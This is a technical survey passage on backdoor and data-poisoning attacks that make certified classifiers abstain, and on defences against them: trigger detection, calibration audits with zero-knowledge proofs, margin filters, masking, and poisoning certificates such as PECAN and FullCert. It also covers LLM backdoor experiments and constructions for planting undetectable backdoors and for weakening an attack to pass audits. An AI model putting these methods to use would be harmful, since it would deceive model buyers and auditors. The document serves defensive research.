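Detection is easy for a defender who knows the trigger, such as the owner of a watermarked dataset. To check a suspicious model for their watermark, Li and colleagues added the trigger to 100 images that the model had classified correctly and measured the drop in the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-10, the drop averaged 0.76. If the true drop were only 0.25, the chance of such a result would be about 10⁻³⁶. Adding a different pattern caused no drop, so a tester who guesses the wrong trigger won't detect the watermark.

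A defender could run the same comparison with a certifier. A few dozen images would be enough to reveal the loss of certificates on the poisoned digit model. Repair should then be easier too. In unlearning, the defender adds the trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model on them. Unlike retraining on clean images alone, this directly penalises the model for responding to the trigger. No published work appears to measure whether unlearning restores certificates. Such a test would have to measure certified accuracy and include variations of the trigger.

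A more sophisticated attacker might use a rule instead of a fixed pattern, so that each triggered input looks different. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through labels cannot make such a rule harder to learn than it was to install. The proof is short:

1. The attacker labels training examples according to whether they satisfy the secret rule.
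2. Training on these examples produces a model that behaves differently on inputs that satisfy the rule.
3. The model therefore separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so the training procedure has learned the rule.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good detector.

If no efficient method can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models stayed at chance accuracy. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training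 examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

The argument seems to extend to random labels, although nobody has tested this. The argument requires a quick way to tell whether the backdoor has been activated, and abstention could be used as the test. The poisoned digit model abstains on 84.4% of triggered digits and 13.4% of clean ones, so this test would be wrong for at most 15.6% of either group. The proof does not cover poison like that of Mehra and colleagues, who optimised the images and left the labels correct.

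The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggered examples, but a buyer inspecting a new model does not have them. Kaneko also tried to generate such examples from the model's weights with a tool that searches for inputs likely to produce the attacker's chosen response. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight pieces of text but mostly failed with ten. An abstention attack has no chosen response to search for, so the tool would need a different target.

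Once the attack begins, however, the defender can collect examples of triggered inputs by saving those that go to the fallback when the model abstains. If 1% of live digits carried the white square, triggered digits would make up only about 6% of the abstentions, compared with about 61% if 20% carried it. An attack large enough to overload the fallback would therefore leave plenty of evidence, but an attack on a few chosen inputs might not.

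### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

A regulator may have to inspect a model whose owner refuses to reveal the weights. Rabanser and colleagues designed an audit for this case to detect their own Mirage attack, which makes a model underconfident on inputs in a region the owner chooses. The audit relies on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time.

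The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled examples and sorts the model's predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is

Σ over bins (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and colleagues trained a network to sort images into 20 broad categories and then made it underconfident about willow trees. The attack's target probability for the correct category was about 19%, but the network still classified 92% of willows correctly. Calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.182, while overall accuracy stayed at 84%. In the confidence bin that the attack targeted, accuracy and confidence differed by 0.58.

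The willows cannot account for most of the rise in the average error. They make up 1% of the reference images, so changing the model's confidence on them can shift the average by at most 0.02. The other 0.1 or so must come from images outside the region, perhaps as a side effect of the extra training. A careful owner might remove much of this side effect by recalibrating the model afterwards, so the error within a single bin is the better signal. The audit checks every bin separately.

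The owner can prove the result without revealing the model by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The owner first commits to a model so that it cannot be swapped later. The owner then proves that this model produced the stated probabilities for each reference image and that the totals in each bin follow from them. The auditor learns only whether every bin's error is below an agreed threshold.

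These proofs take a lot of computation for image models. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that each CIFAR-100 image requires up to 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication on a laptop. At that rate, the full set of 10,000 images could take 38 days. For their model that predicts incomes from census data, the proofs take only 0.73 seconds per person, or about two hours for the whole reference set. They suggest smaller reference sets for large models, but a random sample of 500 CIFAR-100 images would include only about five images of willows.

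The threshold is also hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic allowance for the average error, but their CIFAR-100 model had an error of 0.066 even without the attack. They note that a model can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons, so a failed audit calls for further investigation but does not prove tampering. An owner can also weaken the attack to hide it. When Rabanser and colleagues set the target confidence for willows to about 81%, the average error was only 0.068, although this also made the model less likely to abstain.

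The audit works only if the reference set covers the region that the owner tampered with. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected images from the set. An auditor who suspects discrimination can include people of every occupation or age. But an ordinary reference set contains no images with a secret trigger, and the auditor does not know what to add, so the audit would probably miss the backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues.

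The model might pass a calibration check even if the reference set included triggered images. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and random labels reduce both. A network that is about 30% confident on triggered digits and classifies 29.3% of them correctly is well calibrated, yet the certifier abstains on most of them. The direct attack with four loss terms keeps accuracy high but acts on the certifier's bounds, so confidence on the unaltered image need not fall much. Comparing the share of images certified in different groups of reference examples would measure the damage directly, but those examples would also have to include triggered images.

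### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors above fail because they look for the wrong signs. A better detector could avoid that mistake, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious supplier can sometimes make such a detector impossible. They gave two constructions with different guarantees.

One construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The supplier adds a small circuit that treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute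 but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the extra circuit.

The other construction hides even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to special networks. In a random Fourier feature network, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. The prediction is the sign of

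Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ come from training. The supplier follows this procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the prediction. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, a detector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

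Neither result is about abstention, and the stronger one does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. But the signature circuit can output anything, so a supplier could make it return equal scores for every class and force the certifier to abstain. To stay hidden, the circuit would have to leave the certifier's bounds on clean inputs almost unchanged. Nobody appears to have built such a model, and passing bounds through a cryptographic circuit could easily make them too loose.

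In the Fourier construction, every input to a backdoored network has an adversarial example nearby, so a sound certifier can never issue a certificate at a radius that includes it. If an efficient certifier of this kind could certify honestly trained networks at that radius, the defender could use it to tell them from backdoored ones, which would contradict the theorem. So no efficient, sound certifier can certify these networks at such a radius, with or without a backdoor. A certificate on a clean image rules out any trigger within the certified radius that would change that prediction, but it doesn't protect against the white square, which lies far outside that radius.

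Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network gives the same outputs, but every gradient is zero, whatever loss the buyer uses. It has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. A buyer would at least notice that retraining had no effect and could reject the model.

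A buyer could instead demand proof that the supplier followed an agreed training procedure. This proof would expose the direct attack of Lorenz and colleagues, which changes the loss, but it would not reveal poison in the agreed data. It would also have to cover the random numbers, because the Fourier backdoor changes only these. The buyer could supply them, or the buyer and supplier could generate them together. Rabanser and colleagues note that proofs of training are still feasible only for simple models.

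The theorem gives less reason for pessimism about indirect attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures, but that evidence comes from conventional backdoors. The same filter did no better than chance on random labels, so it remains unclear whether a defender can reliably detect this poison from the model.

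### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor can't be detected, the defender may be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, which averages the model's output over noisy copies of each input, much as randomised smoothing does. The averaging cancels any trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Noise strong enough to hide the white square would probably make most digits unreadable.

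*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains why querying a model on noisy copies of an input is not a reliable way to recover the correct answer. The attacker chooses the input and can corrupt the model's output everywhere near it, with almost no effect on average accuracy. The paper's method instead queries the model at random points that look like ordinary data, where an accurate model is usually right, and calculates the answer from the model's outputs there.

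For example, suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and the user needs 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 41, and asks for 27 + 41 and 58 − 41. The program returns 68 and 17, and the user asks it to add those, which gives 85. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if an attacker corrupted the program's answer to 27 + 58, because the user never has to ask for that sum.

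Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work for three kinds of data. One version can clean an entire model if a few simple patterns in the input bits largely determine the true labels, as in a shallow decision tree. Other versions can correct the model's answers one input at a time if the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Apart from requiring a certain average accuracy, which the defender can check, the proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. They do depend on these assumptions about the true labels, and Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every data distribution.

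It is unclear how to apply this method to a traffic-sign classifier. The sum of two numbers can be calculated from other sums, but nobody knows a rule for calculating one sign's label from the labels of other, randomly chosen signs. The method also returns an answer without a certificate, so using it in a certified classifier would require a certifier for the whole procedure, including its random queries.

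## Filters that use the certifier's own output

Most backdoor detectors look for a target label, which an attack on certification doesn't have. Such an attack must shrink the gap between class scores, though, and a defender can measure that gap directly with a certifier. Lorenz and colleagues called for defences designed for their attack, but the three they tested didn't use the certifier. A defender could use it to rank the training data, to search a finished model for a trigger, or to examine live inputs on which the model abstains. These designs have no known published tests against an abstention attack, so their performance can only be estimated from other experiments.

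All three filters use the certified margin, which is the lower bound on a label's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score. A positive margin certifies the label. The direct attack pushes this margin down to zero on triggered images.

### Missing certificates as evidence

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) proved in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if an attacker changes an input by at most ε and the altered input receives a certificate, the model's prediction is the same for both inputs. This holds because the original lies within ε of the altered input, and the certificate covers everything in that range. If the altered input fails certification, the predictions may differ, and they note that an attacker can exploit such failures to make a model less useful.

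Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate can't distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because wrong predictions can also be certified and attackers may make changes that the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotations. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie near a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. A defender who treats low margins as a sign of poison or triggers relies on a similar heuristic, so its value depends on how many clean inputs also have low margins.

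### Ranking training samples by certified margin

As in a label check, the defender splits the training data into five parts and screens each part with a model trained on the other four. Here, though, the defender computes the certified margin for each sample's given label and removes or reviews the 5% of samples with the lowest margins.

Random-label poison should rank low for two reasons. First, about nine in ten of its labels are wrong. Second, each screening model trains on roughly 480 of the 600 poisoned digits, so it learns the backdoor and gives small margins to the triggered digits it screens. A screening model trained only on clean data would certify triggered digits about as often as clean ones, so the ranking would only check whether labels are correct.

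The filter discards many legitimate samples even if it works perfectly. Suppose 600 of a dataset's 60,000 samples are poisoned. The filter removes the lowest-ranked 5%, or 3,000 samples, so even a perfect ranking discards 2,400 legitimate samples to catch the 600 poisoned ones. If only half of the poisoned samples rank that low, the filter discards 2,700 legitimate samples and leaves 300 poisoned ones. About that many were still enough to remove most certificates from triggered digits.

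The result probably depends on how the defender trains the screening model. With bound-based training at ε = 0.02, the poisoned model of Lorenz and colleagues certified 97.2% of clean digits and classified about 98.8% correctly, so at most 4% of clean digits, or roughly 2,380, would have negative margins. The model certified 33.8% of triggered digits, and a random label would match the certified class one time in ten, so about 580 of the 600 poisoned digits would also have negative margins. Both groups fit within the 3,000 digits with the lowest margins, so the filter would leave about 20 poisoned digits.

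After ordinary training, about 8,000 clean digits would have negative margins. If the poisoned digits were spread evenly among them, the 3,000 digits with the lowest margins would include only about 200 poisoned ones. A defender should therefore screen with a bound-based model even if the final classifier uses another method.

A plain label check would already flag about 540 of the poisoned digits and fewer clean ones, so ranking by margin adds little against random labels. The ranking could help more against an attacker who labels half of the triggered fours "4" and half "9", because neither label would have a large margin.

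Traffic signs are harder to filter by margin. The poisoned bound-based model certified 82.2% of clean signs at ε = 0.005, so at least 1,780 of every 10,000 clean signs would have negative margins, compared with about 100 poisoned ones. Many of these clean signs would probably be blurred, badly lit or rare, and deleting them could make the classifier abstain more often on such signs. Human review avoids this and takes just over four hours for 3,000 images at five seconds each, but a reviewer might miss a faint trigger.

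The defender also has to train five models and certify the whole dataset. With a Lipschitz-bounded network, ranking takes little more computation than classification, but a certifier that needed 100 seconds per image would take 69 days to process 60,000 images on one machine.

Clean-label poison could reverse the ranking. In the one-dimensional example of Mehra and colleagues, the attacker moves training points away from the boundary. If half of the class at −1 moves to −1.3, the boundary shifts to −0.075. The poisoned points are then about 1.23 from the boundary and the untouched points about 0.93, so the filter would remove the untouched points first. Neural networks may behave differently, but a test of this filter should include clean-label poison.

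### Searching for a pattern that shrinks margins

A defender who has only the finished model can adapt the search that Neural Cleanse uses for labels. The defender takes a set of clean images and looks for one pattern that minimises

average of max(0, certified margin with the pattern added) + λ × (number of pixels covered)

where the margin is for the class the model predicts on the unaltered image and λ sets the penalty for large patterns. The search reverses the direct attack. The attacker fixes the trigger and adjusts the weights, while the defender fixes the weights and adjusts the pattern. As in the attack, the floor at zero prevents a few images with very negative margins from dominating the average.

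This design should work well against the direct attack with four loss terms, whose 16-pixel patch destroys most certificates but leaves predictions correct. The defender needs only one search, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one for each of the 43 kinds of traffic sign. But each step of the search requires computing bounds for many images.

Deciding how small a pattern must be to count as suspicious is difficult. Neural Cleanse compares the labels with one another, but a single search has nothing to compare its result with. Covering the middle of a digit would probably destroy certificates in any model. Networks without a backdoor can also be vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) presents a training method to resist these. A network trained this way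 might produce fewer false alarms in a trigger search, though nobody appears to have tried it.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a detector inspired by randomised smoothing, shows how a defender could set the threshold. For each class, it takes one image that the model assigns to that class, makes many noisy copies of it, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images and keeps the largest average, which is close to 1/K for a clean model with K classes. It then trains several clean "shadow" models on a small validation set, computes the same number for each, and flags the inspected model if its number is unusually high in comparison.

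CBD detected 98% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 72% on TinyImageNet and all of them on two other datasets when the triggers were random changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.75. Its false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 10%.

CBD assumes that the backdoor has a single target class, so it would probably miss an attack that uses random labels. Suppose there are ten classes and a conventional backdoor sends 30% of the noisy copies of every non-target image to the target class. The target's average share is then (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37, far above the clean value of 0.1. If random labels instead scatter that 30% evenly over all ten classes, every class's average share stays at 0.1.

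CBD's guarantee also covers only small triggers. The trigger's length must be below

σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

where s is a threshold derived from the shadow models and π is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that land in the target class, taken over the chosen images. With s = 0.2 and π = 0.99, the limit is about 3.2σ. The white square has length 4, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.26, more than the whole range from black to white.

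A defender could keep the shadow models but compare them with the inspected model on the size of the smallest pattern that destroys certificates. But shadow models trained on little data might have small margins, so even small patterns would destroy their certificates and the inspected model's trigger would look normal. Xiang and colleagues had a related problem. A few shadow models with extreme values could make their threshold too high, so they discarded the largest values.

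Some triggers would escape any search for a fixed pattern. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that many backdoors do not act like universal perturbations, including those that respond to a meaningful feature of the scene. The search could also fail if the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, because a partial pattern would give the optimiser no useful gradient.

### Abstentions caused by small input changes

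An attacker can cause abstentions without touching the training data, by making small changes to an input so that the certifier rejects it even though the prediction is still correct. Leino and colleagues call this a degradation attack. Suppose the perturbation radius is 0.02 and a digit lies 0.03 from the nearest input with a different prediction. A precise certifier certifies the digit. If the attacker moves it 0.015 towards that input, the prediction stays the same, but the remaining distance is only 0.015, so certification fails.

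A better certifier would not solve this, because the altered digit does have a different prediction within 0.02. Leino and colleagues showed that run-time checks are over-cautious in this way whether or not the certifier is complete, and their attacks worked against state-of-the-art certified defences. Mangal calls the loss of utility drastic in *Research Statement*. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because certificates help an attacker work out where predictions change. Restricting access may slow an attacker down, but abstentions are often visible anyway.

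The remedy is to train for robustness at radius 2ε but continue to certify at ε. The attacker can move an input by at most ε, so every point within ε of the moved input is within 2ε of the original. If the prediction is constant within 2ε of the original, a complete certifier will still certify the moved input at ε. The same holds for certifiers that use interval bounds, because shrinking the set of inputs never widens those bounds.

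The clean results of Lorenz and colleagues give an idea of the price. The table shows certified robustness in per cent without any attack:

| Training | Digits, ε = 0.02 | Digits, ε = 0.04 | Signs, ε = 0.005 | Signs, ε = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial | 92.1 | 34.4 | 62.5 | 40.1 |
| Bound-based | 97.3 | 95.7 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

With ordinary training, a system that checks digits at radius 0.02 normally abstains on 12.5% of them. Only 18.9% have certificates at 0.04, so small changes to the digits could raise abstention to up to 81.1%. Poisoning with random labels raised it to 84.4% at the same radius. A defender who sees only the abstention rate might not tell the two attacks apart, and fog or a new camera could also raise it.

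Bound-based training for the larger radius reduces accuracy slightly on digits but by about ten points on traffic signs. The distance between classes also limits how far a defender can increase the radius. Mangal and colleagues point out that a classifier can be both accurate and robust at ε only if inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart, so doubling the radius raises the required distance to 4ε.

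The remedy doesn't stop a backdoor whose trigger is much larger than 2ε, and it may make the consequences worse. After poisoning, the bound-based model certified 33.8% of triggered digits at 0.02 and 84.7% at 0.04. By the same reasoning as for ε = 0.05, at least 40% of triggered digits at 0.04 must have received a certified wrong label. A defender who doubles the training radius to prevent degradation could turn abstentions into certified errors.

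Evaluations can penalize rejections. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives each rejection a loss that depends on the size r of the input change, for example (1 − r/ε)^t. Rejecting an unaltered input has a loss of 1, and the loss falls to zero as the change reaches ε. This suits a system that can safely reject heavily altered inputs. But if the attacker wants to overload the fallback, a rejection does the same harm whatever the size of the change, so the defender should also report the unweighted abstention rate.

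### Watching live abstentions for a shared pattern

A backdoor with a fixed trigger leaves the same pattern in many abstained inputs, whereas a degradation attack can change each input differently. The defender can save abstained inputs and look for patterns that are much rarer among the inputs the model answers. If 1% of live digits carried the white square, it would appear in about 6% of the inputs on which the poisoned model abstains but only 0.2% of those it answers.

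That difference would be easy to find on MNIST, where the corners are normally black. The corner of a traffic-sign photograph may contain sky or a white wall, so the defender would need more examples.

Before acting on a pattern, the defender should certify clean inputs with and without it. An attacker could combine a degradation attack with a harmless mark so that the defender blames the mark and covers a useful part of every image. The test would reveal this because adding the mark alone would not affect certification. If the pattern does prevent certification, the defender should repeat the test on a model trained without the suspicious data, because a universal perturbation might affect both models.

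### Masking an input and certifying it again

Once the defender knows where the trigger appears, the simplest response is to cover that area on every input. This preserves the guarantee because setting the same pixels to the same value never increases the distance between two images. A certificate for the masked image therefore also covers every change of up to ε to the original. A black square in the corner hides almost none of a digit, but a trigger in the middle of a traffic sign would be harder to cover without losing information.

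If the trigger's location is unknown, the defender can try masks in different places whenever the model abstains. A black 6 × 6 pixel square, moved at most three pixels at a time, needs 81 positions to cover every possible 4 × 4 trigger on a digit image. The system could return the first masked prediction that the certifier can prove robust.

Masking an image when certification fails breaks the guarantee. Suppose the system certifies a speed-limit sign as "80", and an attacker changes the image by less than ε so that certification fails. The system then masks the left side of the 8 and certifies the result as "30". Both certificates are valid for the images they describe, but the attacker's change has altered the system's answer. Mangal reports a similar flaw in cascading ensembles, a popular way to combine several networks. A cascade can certify an input even though it gives a different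 prediction on another input within ε.

A stricter rule avoids the problem. After the unmasked image fails certification, the system answers only if the unmasked image and all 81 masked versions receive the same prediction and the certifier can prove at least one of the masked predictions. Now take two inputs within ε of each other that both receive answers:

- If the unmasked prediction has a certificate for either input, the other input has the same unmasked prediction. Every answer equals the unmasked prediction, so the answers match.
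- If both answers come from masking, the certificate for one input fixes the prediction for the other under the same mask. All versions of that other input agree, so the answers match again.

How much this rule recovers depends on the attack. After poisoning with random labels, the ordinary model classified only 29.3% of triggered digits correctly, so at most that share could receive a correct answer. After the direct attack with four loss terms, it classified 98.6% correctly, and the mask that hides the trigger might restore the certificate. But every other mask must also leave the prediction unchanged, and the speed-limit sign would fail that test.

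Researchers have built provable defences against visible patches added at run time. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists PatchGuard, which combines masking with a network whose features each depend on only a small part of the image. This network design limits how many features a patch can affect. It is unclear whether it would also limit the effect of a trigger that the network learned to respond to during training.

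Masking also gives the attacker another component to overload. With 81 masks, the poisoned digit model would need an average of up to 11 extra certifications per input on clean traffic, and up to 68 if every input carried the trigger. A Lipschitz-bounded network might handle this load, but a certifier that takes 100 seconds per image could spend more than two hours on one abstained input before passing it to the fallback.

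## Proving a limit on what poisoned data can do

An attacker who knows how a filter, detector or repair method works may be able to evade it. A poisoning certificate is meant to hold against every attacker within a stated limit, because it proves that no allowed change to the training data could have altered the prediction on a given input. Researchers have built such proofs by limiting how many of an ensemble's votes the poison can affect, and by calculating all the weights that poisoned training could produce. Most of these proofs protect the predicted label, but a defender who expects an attack on certification also needs to know whether the poisoned system would still answer rather than abstain.

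### Splitting the data and counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed splitting the training data into many parts and training a separate model on each. A hash function assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content. The models then vote, and the class with the most votes wins. An inserted sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An altered sample can change two, because it may move to another part.

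Suppose a defender splits the 60,000 MNIST digits into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, and all 1,200 models classify a test image as "3". An attacker who inserts 600 samples into 600 different parts could move 600 votes to another digit, which leaves a tie. In the version that *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes, the class with the smaller number wins ties, so "3" would beat "8" but lose to "2". Even a unanimous vote therefore can't have a certificate against more than 600 insertions. If N₁ models vote for the winner and N₂ for the runner-up, the certified number of insertions is

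⌊(N₁ − N₂ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A vote of 900 to 300 has a certificate against 300 insertions, or 299 if the runner-up would win a tie.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions. In a single model, poisoning with random labels needed 300 insertions to remove most certificates from triggered digits. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the images against nine insertions, far fewer than the 500 images that Mehra and colleagues altered to shrink one bird's certificate.

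These proofs vary the training data but keep the test input fixed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that they extend to backdoors if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. This is a reasonable assumption for the white square, which didn't reduce certification in unattacked digit models. If the attacker's 600 randomly labelled images fell at random into 1,200 parts, about 470 parts would receive at least one. The models trained on the other 730 parts would treat triggered digits as if there had been no attack, so most digits should keep their labels. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

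The ensemble always returns the class with the most votes, so it never abstains, but its answers have no run-time certificate. The system can abstain if the defender accepts an answer only when it is certified against, say, 100 insertions, which requires a lead of 200 votes. If an image has a lead of 300 votes on clean data, an attacker who inserts 100 samples can cut the lead to 100. The system then abstains, even though the label is still correct.

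The system is guaranteed to answer only if the lead on clean data is at least 400 votes, because the attacker can reduce the lead by 200 and the rule requires a remaining lead of 200. In general, a system that requires a certificate against r insertions needs a clean lead of about 4r votes to guarantee an answer after r insertions. With 1,200 models, this guarantee covers at most 300 insertions, even if the models vote unanimously.

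Better ways of splitting the data may not raise this limit much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as much as possible from its data. Large gains would then have to come from models that need fewer examples.

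### Adding noise to the data and the input

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, extended randomised smoothing to cover both poisoned data and triggers. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training data.
2. Randomly change some feature values in the sample and in the test input, and some training labels if the attacker could change those.
3. Train a model on the noisy sample and classify the noisy input.
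4. Repeat this with 1,000 models and return the most common class.

Poison and triggers change how likely each noisy dataset and input is, and the proof calculates the largest drop this could cause in the winning class's share of the vote. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the noise has four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% on clean data, and 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% on poisoned data. The winning class has 95% of the vote on clean data. In the worst case, the 5% it loses all falls in the fourth outcome, which poisoning makes four times as likely, so the loss grows to 20% and the class's share falls to 80%.

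A share of 80% is still a majority, so the label is certified. But a system that answered only when the winner had at least 90% of the vote would abstain. The same calculation could bound abstention by requiring the worst-case share to stay above the system's threshold instead of one half. The experiments report only certified labels.

The guarantee also covers only very small triggers in practice. For triggers that change one pixel, certified accuracy was 91.9% on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 when the attacker could modify 3% of the training images, and 29.2% on two CIFAR-10 classes when the attacker could modify 0.2%. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a malware dataset, BagFlip could certify predictions against almost no poisoning. The proof assumes that the attacker modifies existing samples, whereas poisoning with random labels inserts new ones and uses a 16-pixel trigger.

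Training the 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which grows as the defender reuses the same models for more predictions. The defender therefore has to set the number of predictions in advance and retrain the models once the system reaches it.

### Ensembles whose members can abstain

The same team avoided random noise in a later method. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, train one model on each part of the data and run an ordinary certifier on each model's prediction. The certifier checks whether any allowed trigger could change that prediction, and a model that fails the check abstains from the vote. If N₁ models certify the winner, N₂ certify the runner-up and N₃ abstain, the ensemble withstands

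⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions. For example, suppose 900 of 1,200 models certify "3", 100 certify "8" and 200 abstain. If "3" wins ties, the ensemble has a certificate against 300 insertions. If the 200 had certified "3" as well, it would have one against 500.

The proof has to assume that a trigger could make an abstaining model vote for the runner-up, so an abstention counts against the winner as much as a vote for the runner-up. An attacker can therefore remove the ensemble's certificate by breaking the individual models' certificates, without changing any labels. Poisoned samples can break the certificates only of models trained on the parts of the data they enter, but a small change to the live input might break every model's certificate at once.

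Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on conventional backdoors, which aim to cause wrong answers. They poisoned 0.2% of the image data and 0.1% of the malware data. The table compares PECAN's results with those of partition aggregation, in per cent. "Attack succeeds" means the trigger turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

| Data and defence | Triggered: correct | Triggered: attack succeeds | Triggered: abstains | Clean: abstains |
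|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes, partition aggregation | 24.6 | 6.2 | 69.2 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes, PECAN | 22.9 | 0.9 | 77.3 | 24.0 |
| MNIST, either method | 80.9 | 0.5 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Malware, partition aggregation | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| Malware, PECAN | 29.5 | 2.2 | 68.4 | 56.4 |

On CIFAR-10, PECAN almost eliminated wrong answers but abstained on 77% of triggered images. That abstention rate would suit an attacker who wanted to overload the fallback. Part of the increase over clean inputs may come from the mix of classes rather than the attack, because the triggered images seem to come from only one of the two classes. The malware comparison has a similar problem, since its triggered set contains only malware.

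Abstention did not rise on MNIST, but this is evidence for partitioning rather than for PECAN as a whole. The setting τ controls the trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions, and at the value chosen for MNIST, PECAN is equivalent to partition aggregation.

A stricter proof can cause much more abstention, even on clean inputs. In the malware tests, partition aggregation abstained on 5.2% of clean programs, while PECAN, which uses the stricter proof, abstained on 56.4%. When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN answer every time, it classified 74.5% of triggered malware correctly, and the attack succeeded on the other 25.5%. An operator with limited fallback capacity might prefer a setting between these extremes.

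Zhang and colleagues mention that attackers might learn to make PECAN abstain and recommend a fallback or human review, but they did not test such an attack. The method also takes a lot of computation for large networks. With α,β-CROWN as the certifier, checking one TinyImageNet image with 100 networks took 42 minutes.

### Carrying bounds through every training step

An ensemble changes the classifier that the defender deploys. The team that devised the certification backdoors developed a proof for a single, normally trained network instead. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, treat training and prediction as one long calculation and carry ranges through all of it:

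1. Replace each training image with the range of values its pixels could have had, for example within 0.0001 of the recorded value.
2. Pass these ranges through the network to get a range for each score and for the loss.
3. Work backwards to get a range for the gradient of each weight, which determines how training will change that weight.
4. Subtract the gradient range, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weight's current range.
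5. Repeat this for every training step. The final ranges contain every network that the allowed poison could have produced, along with some that it could not.
6. For a test input, bound the scores over all these networks and all allowed changes to the input. Issue a certificate if the same class wins in every case.

The last step covers poisoning and run-time changes together. A defender can use it offline to assess a test set or online to check live predictions.

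The ranges widen at every training step because subtracting one range from another adds their widths. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training moves it towards a value c that the attacker can place anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. With the loss (w − c)²/2, the gradient is w − c. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with

w − 0.1(w − c) = 0.9w + 0.1c

A larger w has a larger gradient, which pulls it back, so the true range never becomes wider than 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats w and its gradient as unrelated and misses this correction. Starting from a known weight, the widths develop as follows:

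| Training steps | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |

Lorenz and colleagues analysed a simplified setting in which the loss has a single minimum. Training began to diverge as soon as the range of weights included the optimum. They concluded that the bounds stay tighter with fewer steps and a lower learning rate.

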